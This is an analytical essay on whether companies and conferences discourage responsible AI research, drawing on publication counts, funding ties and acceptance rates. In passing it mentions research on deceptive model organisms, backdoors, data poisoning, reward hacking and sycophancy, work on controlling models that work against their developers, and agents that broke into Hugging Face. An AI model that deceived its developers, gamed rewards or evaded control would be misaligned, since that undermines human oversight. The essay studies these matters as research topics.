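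Avoiding a measurement because the answer might be embarrassing falls between suppressing a finding and lacking the time to look for one. One of Wang's interviewees said that companies fear even weak lawsuits, because a court can force them to hand over internal documents, and that they were unsure whether responsible AI work might itself create legal risk. A manager who refuses a bias test for this reason has no finding to suppress yet, but the refusal still depends on what the test might reveal. The interview is weaker evidence than the messages from Meta's lawyers in the Washington case, but it suggests that similar reasoning exists elsewhere.

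Experiments could separate these explanations much better than more interviews. To test for neglect, researchers could show managers from many companies a list of proposed projects with the same cost, delay and number of affected users. A random half of the managers would see a proposal to investigate why an app is slow for some customers, and the other half would see one to investigate why it is less accurate for some ethnic groups. If managers funded both equally often, the problem would be a general reluctance to fix things.

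A test for selective suppression could resemble Ceci's experiment with ethics boards. Each company reviewer would read one of two versions of a short paper with identical methods, reporting either that a chatbot treats two groups equally or that it doesn't. If reviewers found more faults with the methods in the unwelcome version, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the paper's quality or to concern about trade secrets. Managers and reviewers might behave better in an experiment than at work, so finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding one.

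Companies could also run randomized trials. A company with 40 product teams could choose 20 at random and give their members credit for faults they find before launch, then compare how many tests each group ran and how many people stayed in responsible AI work after a year. Technology companies already have the skills to do this because they test small product changes on random groups of users. Outside researchers would need a company's permission and should settle their right to publish the results before the trial begins.

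## What counts of published papers and funding show

Researchers can count a company's published papers without permission, so their counts can cover hundreds of companies over many years. These counts can show whether responsible AI work is growing and which subjects companies leave to other researchers, but not which papers managers kept from being published.

### Growth at the main conferences

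The latest figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics about AI. It uses keywords to count responsible AI papers at six conferences: AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which accept AI research of all kinds, and AIES and FAccT, which specialise in AI's effects on society. The count was 329 in 2019, 696 in 2022 and 1,521 in 2025, up 19% from 2024.

Papers on security and safety rose from 276 in 2023 to 641 in 2025, and papers on fairness and bias rose from 212 to 462 (a paper can count under both headings). This growth would be hard to explain if employers and funders were driving people out of the field on a large scale.

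But AI research as a whole grew about as fast. In 2025 responsible AI papers made up about 8% of those accepted at each of the four general conferences, a share the index describes as flat since 2019. AAAI's share, however, fell sharply from about 13% in 2024. The index gives no separate share for safety, but security and safety together accounted for 42% of the responsible AI papers. If the mix of subjects was similar at the general conferences, the two probably made up between 3% and 4% of all papers accepted there.

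A flat share could mean that nobody is discouraging the work. But the index counts everyone's papers together, so it could also mean that universities are publishing more of this work while companies publish less.

The figures by country changed much more. The number of responsible AI papers with American authors fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while the number with Chinese authors rose from 322 to 812. The deadlines for most of the six conferences had already passed when the US government told its research partners in March 2025 to stop giving priority to fairness, so that instruction is probably not the main cause of the American decline. The index doesn't show whether the number of American papers on other AI subjects also fell. Changes this large in one year may partly reflect how the compilers assigned papers to countries.

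### How much companies publish

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, asked whether companies that do AI research also study its ethical and social effects. They analysed more than 6 million articles and 32 million patent citations from 2010 to 2022, using three methods to identify responsible AI papers. Of 519 firms, only 34.5% had published any responsible AI research. Companies also covered a narrower range of topics than universities did, and their patents rarely cited responsible AI research.

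Some of these gaps are weaker evidence of discouragement than they seem. If a firm publishes five AI papers, each with an 8% chance of being about responsible AI, there is about a two-thirds chance that none of them will be. Patents describe inventions, so applicants have little reason to cite a paper showing that a hiring tool is biased. The study is good evidence that most companies didn't publish this kind of research, but it doesn't show that any of them stopped their staff from doing so.

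The data also end in the year ChatGPT appeared. Since then, the yearly number of responsible AI papers at the six conferences tracked by the AI Index has more than doubled, and people interviewed describe more formal responsible AI jobs at companies. We can't tell from this how many of the 519 firms publish such work now.

A newer study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), gives a more favourable picture of the largest companies. It compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six leading American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly about models that produce text. With help from an OpenAI model, the researchers judged from titles and abstracts that 1,178 of the papers concerned safety or reliability. They divided credit for joint papers among institutions in proportion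 to each one's number of authors.

By this measure, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The two studies are consistent because Ahmed and colleagues looked at hundreds of firms, while Strauss and colleagues chose five very large ones, including two that were founded with safety as part of their mission. "Reliability" also includes work that any company would want to do to keep its customers, such as preventing repeated software failures.

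Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each received more citations for their safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities. This is evidence against the idea that companies allow only trivial safety research. But company papers on AI tend to attract more citations whatever their subject, as *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) found for the previous decade. Companies have larger models and more computing power than most universities, and their work gets more attention online. Citations also measure only the influence of published papers.

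Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that institutions of both kinds published less in 2024 than in 2023, and that output fell particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. That fits accounts of stricter publication rules there, but it also fits the lab's new role developing Gemini, which would have left researchers less time to write papers. The fall covered generative AI research in general, so it doesn't suggest that Google singled out work on harm.

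### The subjects companies choose

A company that publishes plenty of safety research may still avoid subjects that would embarrass it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They searched the companies' websites and a large online collection of papers and found 80 papers. They sorted each into one of 11 categories by reading its title and abstract.

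The largest category, with 31 papers, was about better ways to train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Another 19 were about explaining what happens inside a model. Only one was about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to test remedies. There were no papers on the dangers of AI systems interacting with each other, and none on controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

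Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, regulatory compliance and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but turned out to make chatbots more helpful. Three categories, including model organisms and the dangers of interacting systems, had few or no papers, and companies seemed unlikely to gain much more reason to study them.

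This pattern looks like an ordinary preference for useful research. A researcher who wants to study interacting systems may struggle to get computing power even if no one at the company would object to the results. The study therefore provides little evidence about selective suppression. It also counts papers by subject, and a paper on a popular subject can still have unwelcome findings.

The counts are also more than two years old, a long time in this field. Delaney and colleagues did not include control among the three categories they expected companies to keep neglecting, and companies have since taken it up. OpenAI, for example, now monitors its own agents for misbehaviour. Work on interacting systems has also become more urgent, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 operated as a swarm.

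Strauss and colleagues were more interested in what happens after a company releases a model. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas where deployed AI could do serious harm. Only 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. Their counts by area, adjusted for authorship, were:

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share of these papers about safety or reliability |
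|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation and spam | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Audits, standards and documentation | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

If companies had written about these areas at the same rate as universities, they would have published about 93 such papers in five years instead of 67. The gap is real but not enormous, and it varies by topic. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to false statements and coding errors than universities did, although these are faults in their own products. They devoted a much smaller share to misinformation and medicine.

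The last column is a reason for caution, because only 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability, and most of the others probably just used AI for some financial task. Universities also have medical schools, which may explain much of the difference in medicine. The search counted a paper as medical only if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so it could easily have missed a company paper about wrong drug doses.

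In another way, the comparison is too favorable to companies, because it ignores their better access to data. They have records of how millions of people use their chatbots, while academics mostly rely on press reports and small collections of conversations. Companies should therefore find it easier to study persuasion or addiction in practice. Yet Strauss and colleagues found only six company papers in the category that covers persuasion, and none from companies or academics on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

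They attribute the gap partly to commercial incentives, since a detailed study of harm could help somebody sue the company. They also attribute it to the influence of people who worry most about catastrophic risk and therefore study the model itself rather than its everyday use. If they are right about the second cause, some of the gap reflects what safety researchers want to work on rather than discouragement.

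The study also left out system cards, which can contain test results on bias, persuasion and false statements, so the count understates what the companies have disclosed. But disclosure in general got worse in 2025. The AI Index reports that companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades what they reveal about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 the next year.

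### How suppression can disappear in the totals

Suppose a company's researchers write 1,000 drafts in a year. Two hundred are about responsible AI, and 40 of those criticise the company's products. The company's internal publication reviewers approve 90% of drafts in general but only 50% of the critical ones.

| | Drafts | Published if reviewers treat all drafts equally | Published with selective suppression |
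|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Responsible AI, not critical of products | 160 | 144 | 144 |
| Responsible AI, critical of products | 40 | 36 | 20 |
| All papers | 1,000 | 900 | 884 |
| Responsible AI as a share of all papers | 20% | 20% | 18.6% |

The company has suppressed 16 of the 36 critical papers (44%) that would otherwise have appeared, but this lowers responsible AI's share of its publications only from 20% to 18.6%. Chance alone could produce a drop of about that size from one year to the next, so an outsider would have no reason to suspect anything.

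Growth in output makes the loss even harder to see. Suppose the company treated all drafts equally last year and published 180 papers on responsible AI. This year its researchers write 20% more drafts of every kind, and reviewers start to suppress critical ones at the rate above. The company will publish about 197 responsible AI papers and can truthfully announce a record. A large total, such as Jeff Dean's figure for Google in 2020, therefore provides little evidence about selective suppression.

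Counting critical papers separately would be more informative. In the example, their share of published responsible AI papers falls from 20% to 12%, a noticeable drop, but an outsider would need to know that 20% was normal. Universities could provide a rough benchmark, though academics may simply be more interested in criticising products. Self-censorship would make even this count unreliable, because researchers who expect a refusal might write only 20 critical drafts, which the company could then approve at the usual rate.

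Companies do publish research on failures in their own models. Strauss and colleagues mention Anthropic's work on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers intended). Other examples are Google's paper on personal data in language models, Twitter's findings on photo cropping and Anthropic's October 2026 report on Claude.

These papers are strong evidence against a general ban on embarrassing results at those companies. They are weaker evidence that the companies treat such results fairly, because the company in the example also published 20 critical papers. The papers don't show how many drafts reviewers refused. A company that wanted to clear itself could publish yearly counts of the drafts it reviewed, approved, changed and refused, with separate counts for those with unfavourable findings. An embedded assessor could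 decide which findings were unfavourable, so that outsiders wouldn't have to trust the company's judgment.

### What companies spend on responsible AI

Funding is harder to count than papers because companies rarely publish the budgets of their responsible AI teams. The AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed business leaders at companies in many industries outside China. Among companies with at least $30 billion in yearly revenue, 41% expected to invest $25 million or more in responsible AI. The share of all surveyed companies with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025.

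Twenty-five million dollars is less than 0.1% of $30 billion. It would be more useful to compare it with the same companies' total spending on AI, but the survey results don't include that figure. Asked about the main obstacles, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, 48% named a lack of resources or budget, and only 14% named a lack of support from executives. These answers are consistent with the interview studies, which found far more neglect than opposition. But the respondents were business leaders, so they may understate how often a lack of executive support is an obstacle.

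### Company money in universities

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) studied company funding of academics who might otherwise be independent critics. They looked up all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They used personal websites and published CVs to record whether each professor had ever received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

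Of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received company money. The researchers could not determine the funding of another 16. The share among all 49 would be 39% if none of those 16 had taken company money, and 71% if all of them had.

The rate was also 58% among professors working on AI of any kind (48 of 83). Companies therefore don't seem to have funded ethics researchers unusually often. They funded AI departments in general, which included ethics researchers. That makes a deliberate plan to win over critics less likely, although a professor who depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it, whatever the reason for the grant.

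Under a broader definition that included past jobs, internships and support during a PhD, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had some financial connection to the companies. This figure is weaker evidence of influence, because a summer internship ten years ago doesn't give a company much control over what a professor writes today. Abdalla and Abdalla say they are not suggesting that such ties consciously bias anyone.

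They argue that funding can influence research without any intention to manipulate it. Professors need grants, so they may adjust their questions to suit the people who award them. A company that sees fairness as a technical problem will tend to fund people who share that view. Google has used similar reasoning, when it questioned a campaign group's critical research because Oracle, a competitor, had funded the group.

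The paper compares technology companies with the tobacco industry, whose research council paid for nearly 2,600 scientific papers by 1986. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people in charge of funding, often lawyers, rejected proposals that accepted smoking was dangerous. Historians know this because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. Without them, the council's list of grants would have looked like generous support for medicine.

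Nothing comparable has come out about technology companies' grants to academics, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove an intention to influence. Their comparison is useful mainly because it identifies what would count as proof, which is the proposals a company turned down and its reasons. Without that evidence, researchers could compare professors who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see whose later work was more critical of the company.

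A few studies have examined what people with company ties write, as well as counting those ties. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, analysed about 10,000 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. They searched the full text for words that identified the authors' employers, then compared papers from universities, companies and collaborations between the two. Company papers took up fashionable technical topics about two years earlier. But according to Färber and Tampakis's summary, the researchers found no significant difference in how often the groups used terms connected with social impact.

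This is some evidence against the idea that company researchers avoid the subject altogether. But the search couldn't distinguish a paper that found a serious harm from one that mentioned fairness in its last paragraph. The papers also predate Google's sensitive topics review and the commercial race that followed ChatGPT, so the result may no longer hold.

Medicine has much better evidence on whether funding affects findings, because researchers can compare many trials of similar drugs. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites reviews showing that trials paid for by drug companies are more likely to favour the sponsor's product. The methods of these trials can be sound. The bias comes partly from which results get published and how researchers interpret them, as in the worked example.

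For AI, Young and colleagues rely on one example rather than statistics. In 2021 the FAccT conference published an audit of software made by Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants. Pymetrics helped fund the university team that did the audit, and the team agreed to examine only certain criteria. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

The arrangement also let the researchers see source code and design details that Pymetrics normally kept secret, which an entirely external audit would have missed. Four employees were among the authors, which at least made the connection visible. But under the agreed limits, the audit couldn't answer some of the questions a critic would have asked, and a reader who saw only that a respected conference had accepted it might not realise this. None of this shows that the results were wrong or that the team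 left anything out.

Young and colleagues also write, citing Abdalla and Abdalla, that a "large majority" of AI ethics faculty at top American departments have received technology company funding. That is true only under the broad definition of funding, which includes jobs and student support. Of the 33 professors whose funding is known, 19 received grants or awards themselves, and some of those professors work in Toronto.

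Some people at FAccT shared the worry about company influence. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer and colleagues, 2022) reports an anonymous survey of 60 authors, reviewers and organisers. One participant wrote that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". The survey does not show how many papers company influence changed. When FAccT (2023) reviewed its sponsorship policy, it listed the article by Young and colleagues among the writing it had considered.

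## Peer review and sponsorship at AI conferences

Those conference counts leave out papers that reviewers rejected. Some researchers complain that reviewers undervalue work on harm, while others say that the conferences' ethics rules make such work harder to publish. The conferences also take money from AI companies, whose staff write, review and help select the papers.

### From impact statements to a checklist

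In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring a broader impact statement in which authors discussed "possible societal consequences—both positive and negative" (*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, 2021). The organisers asked reviewers to check whether the statement was adequate, but said that no paper would be rejected solely because of it. However, they also warned in the call for papers that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) points out that the two messages conflicted. An author who described a serious misuse in detail could reasonably wonder whether the description would count against the paper.

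In a sample of the statements examined by the same study, some authors named particular harms, such as biased decisions or lost jobs, and suggested remedies, while others stayed vague. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) lists several causes of weak statements, including a lack of guidance, the time they take and institutional pressure. Company authors generally also had to get their statements through internal publication review, so a bland statement may not reflect what they thought.

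NeurIPS dropped the separate section in 2021 and gave authors a checklist instead. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) explains that the organisers wanted to give authors more flexibility in discussing the subject. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences in language research, based its own checklist largely on the NeurIPS one and expects every paper to discuss its limitations and any effects on society.

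In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) still tells authors to consider negative effects, but lets them choose where to discuss them. Any discussion in the main text counts towards the nine-page limit, whereas the 2020 statement did not count. A paragraph about harm now leaves less room for experiments, unless the authors put it in an appendix, which reviewers may not read.

ICML has required an impact statement since 2024 and doesn't count it towards the page limit. But authors who see nothing worth discussing can use a standard sentence to say that their work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICLR encourages but doesn't require an ethics statement, and expects everyone to follow a code of ethics. Reviewers at all three conferences can flag a paper for ethical concerns.

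### What ethics reviewers can do

Conferences have rejected very few papers on ethical grounds. In 2020 NeurIPS sent advisers only the flagged papers that had also received strong technical reviews, 13 out of about 9,500 submissions. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic data. In 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others conditionally, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). The organisers of ICLR 2023 screened 190 flagged papers, about 4% of submissions.

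These counts leave out papers that reviewers marked down for ethical reasons without flagging them, and papers that authors never submitted because they expected trouble. Still, if ethics review were a major obstacle, there would probably be more than a handful of rejections.

Ethics review at NeurIPS is now mostly advisory. NeurIPS (2026) says in its call for ethics reviewers that the ordinary reviewers and chairs make all decisions, and that ethics review is not a punishment. Each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers and suggests how the authors could reduce the risks. The chairs may reject a paper that grossly violates the code of ethics. When they have done so, they have given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to resubmit.

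Ethics reviewers look for problems that are mostly also subjects of responsible AI research. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) lists discrimination, privacy, deception, safety, human rights and the environment, among others. Reviewers are supposed to flag systems that discriminate, not studies that measure discrimination, but those studies may raise other concerns. Measuring racial bias usually requires data on people's race, and testing a company's chatbot for faults can break the company's terms of use.

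A NeurIPS review form reproduced in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) has one option for flagging concerns about consent, surveillance and data storage, and another for copyright, licences and terms of use. On the form's rating scale, "mostly unaddressed ethical considerations" is among the reasons for a strong reject. The conference's code of ethics makes some allowance for authors who couldn't obey the law because of human rights violations, such as restrictions on free expression. It is less clear that this would help someone who broke a chatbot's terms of use to test it.

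Outsiders can't check whether this happens often, because NeurIPS doesn't publicly label the papers that reviewers flag, and authors may publish their ethics reviews only if their paper is accepted. This protects authors from embarrassment, but it also hides whether reviewers flag audits of face recognition more often than work on face recognition itself.

The two ethics review chairs at NeurIPS 2026 work for Microsoft Research and Intel. That would worry anyone who thinks companies have too much influence over the field. However, the chairs don't decide which papers to accept, and reviewers generally don't know who wrote the papers. Many people with the right experience work in industry, and a conference that excluded them would have trouble finding enough reviewers.

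### Acceptance rates by subject

ICLR is the best place to test whether reviewers disfavour responsible AI work, because it publishes scores and decisions for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper's reviews only if its authors agree, which they rarely do. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found public reviews of about 4,562 accepted NeurIPS 2024 papers but only 268 rejected ones, and concluded that this sample couldn't support a comparison by subject.

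They therefore analysed 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026, of which the conference accepted 30.4%. The acceptance rate across 146 research topics ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a method of building 3D scenes from photographs.

At ICLR 2024, the area for fairness, safety, privacy and other societal questions was one of three whose acceptance rates fell furthest below the average. This is the most direct support for the complaint that reviewers disfavour such work. But authors chose their papers' areas themselves, and Xu and colleagues warn that unclear definitions may explain part of the result. The other two areas were general machine learning and representation learning for computer vision, neither of which is likely to embarrass a company.

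ICLR then replaced the label with a broader one that added alignment. One rate for the new area would therefore combine two research communities that reviewers may treat quite differently. For 2026, narrower topics are more informative:

| Subject at ICLR 2026 | Accepted | All papers, counted the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing false statements by language models | 28.7% | 28.5% |
| Graph neural networks | 19.8% | 28.5% |
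| Keyword "security" | 16.3% | 27.4% |
| Keyword "backdoor" | 13.5% | 27.4% |
| Keyword "tabular" | 13.3% | 27.4% |
| Keyword "quantum" | 11.5% | 27.4% |
| Keyword "poison" | 10.8% | 27.4% |

The first two rows come from Xu and colleagues. The keyword rates come from BestHub's *Why Do Papers with a '?' in the Title*, a reposted blog article that doesn't give the number of papers used to calculate them. Both sources used records collected by the website Paper Copilot, so they aren't independent.

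Papers on reducing false statements were accepted at about the average rate in 2026. They did better in 2025, when ICLR accepted 41.0% of them compared with 32.2% of all papers. But there were only 39 of them, so the difference was about three papers. Papers about security, including work on backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from), were accepted much less often than average. Some of that work is responsible AI research by any definition.

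Yet reviewers were just as hard on papers about quantum computing and tables of data, which nobody has an obvious motive to suppress. Security papers also used to be popular. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) sorted submissions to ICLR 2020 into clusters and found that the most successful cluster was about attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see. ICLR accepted 53% of these papers, about twice its overall rate. Companies presumably disliked having their models attacked in 2020 as much as they do now, so a change in fashion explains the reversal better than company pressure does.

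NeurIPS accepted 24.52% of the 21,575 papers submitted to its main track in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It accepted 40 of the 496 position papers it fully considered, or about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting new experiments. The low rate probably hurts researchers who want to argue that the field should change how it works, since many of them write in this form. But 2025 was the position paper track's first year, and an author defending rapid development would have faced the same odds.

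### Why a low rate need not show bias

The simplest alternative explanation is that the papers were worse. Acceptance rates can't rule this out, because they don't measure quality separately. Reviewers' scores don't either, since reviewers who dislike a subject would give papers on it lower scores.

Reviewers in different fields may also use the scale differently. Fairness papers go mostly to reviewers who know about fairness, and they may be stricter or more generous than robotics reviewers. Area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend decisions, might then correct for this. Xu and colleagues found that papers on topics with low acceptance rates tended to get lower scores, and that ICLR also accepted a smaller share of them than of other papers with the same score. Among papers with a score of about 5, ICLR accepted 52.6% in the five most successful topics and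 6.6% in the five least successful.

Those are the extremes; in 2026, two typical topics differed by about six percentage points at that score. Xu and colleagues tested several explanations, including reviewers' confidence and each subject's growth rate, but none accounted for the differences. They don't conclude that area chairs were biased, because a chair may know something relevant that the score leaves out.

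Withdrawals also affect acceptance rates. ICLR (2026) reports accepting 27.4% of all 19,525 valid submissions. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the organisers rejected others for breaking rules. Of the 13,763 that got a decision, ICLR accepted 39%. Suppose two subjects each have 100 submissions, and ICLR accepts 39% of the papers that get a decision in each. If authors withdraw 10 papers in one subject and 40 in the other, the overall acceptance rates will be 35% and 23%. But withdrawals aren't independent of reviewers' opinions. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* (2026) lists an average score of 3.36 for withdrawn papers and 3.96 for rejected ones, so many authors probably withdrew because their reviews were bad.

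The scores from 2026 need extra care. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website ICLR uses to manage reviews, and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Some reviewers then faced threats and pressure to change their scores. The organisers restored all scores to their values before authors replied, and asked new area chairs to judge how the discussions would have ended. Low scores for a subject in 2026 may therefore reflect criticism that authors had already answered.

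Authors also choose where to send their work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences and describes three smaller ones, AIES, FAccT and EAAMO, as the main home of research on fairness, accountability and auditing, though they published only 2.5% of the papers. If the best fairness researchers prefer these conferences, the fairness papers at ICLR will be weaker on average even if its reviewers are fair. Acceptance rates can't distinguish this from a case where researchers choose the smaller conferences because ICLR's reviewers have treated them badly, which would make the weaker papers at ICLR a result of discouragement.

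An average or high acceptance rate doesn't show that reviewers are fair, because authors who expect hostility may submit only their strongest papers, which should do better than average. A whole area's success also doesn't show how reviewers treat its more uncomfortable findings. In 2025 ICLR gave one of its outstanding paper awards to *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind. The paper explains why the safety training of chatbots is so easy to get around. Three of its four reviewers gave it 10 out of 10. The scores and the award are strong evidence that reviewers will reward safety research about a flaw in commercial products, at least when it offers a clear technical explanation and a remedy.

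Chance matters most in individual cases, so a researcher whose paper on bias is rejected once learns very little about what reviewers think of bias research. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that NeurIPS had two separate committees review 10% of its 2021 submissions. They disagreed about 23% of these papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process. Tied scores add to the uncertainty. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) simulates ICLR 2027 and puts 17% of papers above the average rating where the line for acceptance falls and another 21% exactly on it, so a conference that accepts 32% would have to choose among papers with the same average rating.

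### Values, limitations and speculation

Reviewers could put responsible AI work at a disadvantage without disliking it, if they reward qualities that such work tends to lack. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who audits AI systems, and colleagues annotated the reasons that authors gave for their work in 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS. The most common were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed any potential harm.

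This is good evidence about what successful papers emphasise, but not direct evidence about reviewers, because Birhane and colleagues didn't look at rejected papers, and citations depend on readers as well as reviewers. The papers date from 2008–09 and 2018–19, before NeurIPS asked authors about broader impact. And a paper that makes a standard calculation faster may have few specific harms to discuss. But if reviewers share these values, they may respond to a team's six months of work documenting how a hiring system fails older applicants by asking what is new about the method.

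Researchers who worked on *REAL ML* (2022) also feared that reviewers would use any limitation they admitted as a reason to reject their paper. For that study, Smith and colleagues worked with 30 researchers in machine learning and related fields on exercises for describing a study's limitations. Disclosing limitations is especially important in responsible AI, because the limits of a method are often where it starts to cause harm. For example, a medical model tested only on adults may be dangerous for children.

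To address authors' fear that admitting limitations will count against them, NeurIPS says in its checklist that it will tell reviewers not to penalise such honesty. Requiring every author to discuss limitations, as ACL Rolling Review does, probably works better, because an honest author stands out less when everyone has to admit something. Authors who admit only trivial faults still have an advantage.

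Smith and colleagues studied what researchers expected, not what reviewers did, so the fear may be exaggerated. Reviewers have been willing to accept some kinds of criticism. *Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022) analysed 5,453 accepted papers and 14,974 rejected ones, mostly from 2007 to 2021. It measured whether each paper mainly improved on earlier methods or mainly criticised them, for instance by showing that a test was misleading. Strongly critical papers were accepted more often than average. But criticising other people's methods is very different from admitting faults in one's own, and the study didn't measure criticism of AI's effects on society.

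Researchers who study catastrophic risk complain instead that reviewers dismiss their work as speculative. Their papers may concern systems more capable than any that exist, so reviewers can't ask for an experiment that would settle the question. Reviewers can fairly object to a claim that no evidence could currently support, though researchers can also fairly answer that waiting for evidence of a catastrophe defeats the purpose of the research.

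These complaints are hard to assess because they usually reach the public without the reviews. They may stem partly from who does the reviewing. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) notes that researchers from many backgrounds had joined the field, so a paper's reviewers often had different values from its authors. A reviewer who has spent years improving image classifiers may see little point in a paper about deceptive models, even if it is well argued.

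Conferences have nevertheless accepted some work of this kind. In 2024, ICLR published *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which argues that future AI systems might learn to deceive the people who train them. The same year, ICML gave one of its few oral presentations to a paper on controlling models that may be working against their developers. That paper included experiments, which are probably the best answer to the criticism that such work is speculative. Researchers can test more of these fears directly as models improve.

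NeurIPS (2026) lets authors label a paper "Concept & Feasibility" if it presents a highly original idea that one paper can't fully validate. The guidelines still require these papers to meet a high standard of significance and originality. Authors with speculative arguments now have a suitable category, but they may not find it any easier to get their papers accepted.

Some alignment researchers have decided to start a journal. *An alignment journal coming soon* describes peer review in the field as "particularly fragmented". *An alignment journal features and policies* says that workshops filter poorly for quality and don't provide the formal publications that help a career. Online forums are much faster, but only the most popular posts reliably get close attention from experts, and universities rarely reward people for reviewing there. The founders mainly complain that too few people review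 alignment research carefully. That shortage would discourage good work in the field even if no reviewer opposed it.

### Pressure to withhold risky findings

Some people want conferences to be stricter with dangerous research, including work meant to prevent harm, such as looking for ways around a model's safeguards. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, one of its early language models, because it feared misuse. The delay started a long argument about whether AI researchers should publish everything they find.

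The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed that conferences demand more of papers that reviewers consider riskier, and that panels of outside experts help with difficult decisions. One of its examples was a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Researchers pressed the publisher, Springer, to withdraw it. The institute also wanted conferences to keep a record of papers they reject as too risky, including each paper's subject and the authors' employers. Such a record would make it possible to check whether reviewers apply the rule evenly, which can't be done now because of the secrecy around ethics flags.

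NeurIPS has adopted a milder version. Its code of ethics bans research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Under the code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and anyone who finds a security flaw should follow the system owner's "responsible disclosure procedures". This usually means telling the company privately and giving it time to fix the problem before publishing.

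Such private warnings can work well. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who had complained about Google's lawyers four years earlier, showed how to steal part of a commercial language model by asking it questions. The team warned the affected companies, including OpenAI and Google, before publishing, and the paper won an award at ICML. But the rule gives companies some control over their critics. If a developer has no disclosure procedure, or has one that excludes biased answers, a researcher can't be sure how to comply. Fairness researchers also have less reason to keep their findings private, because a biased hiring tool can harm applicants without anyone exploiting those findings, and the harm may continue while the company considers its reply.

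The main argument against stricter rules is that they drive work out of reviewers' sight. Academics whose paper is rejected can post it online the same day, without the changes an ethics reviewer might have suggested. A company can use the finding without publishing it, so its competitors, its customers and the public never learn about the danger. Researchers who want to avoid the rules could also describe a risky project in more innocent terms, which would make the risk harder to notice.

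Cryptographers have mostly favored openness. They publish attacks on one another's codes and share their designs because secret designs tend to have flaws that nobody has looked for, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute acknowledges. The comparison is only partly reassuring for AI, because a company can replace a code once somebody has broken it but can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

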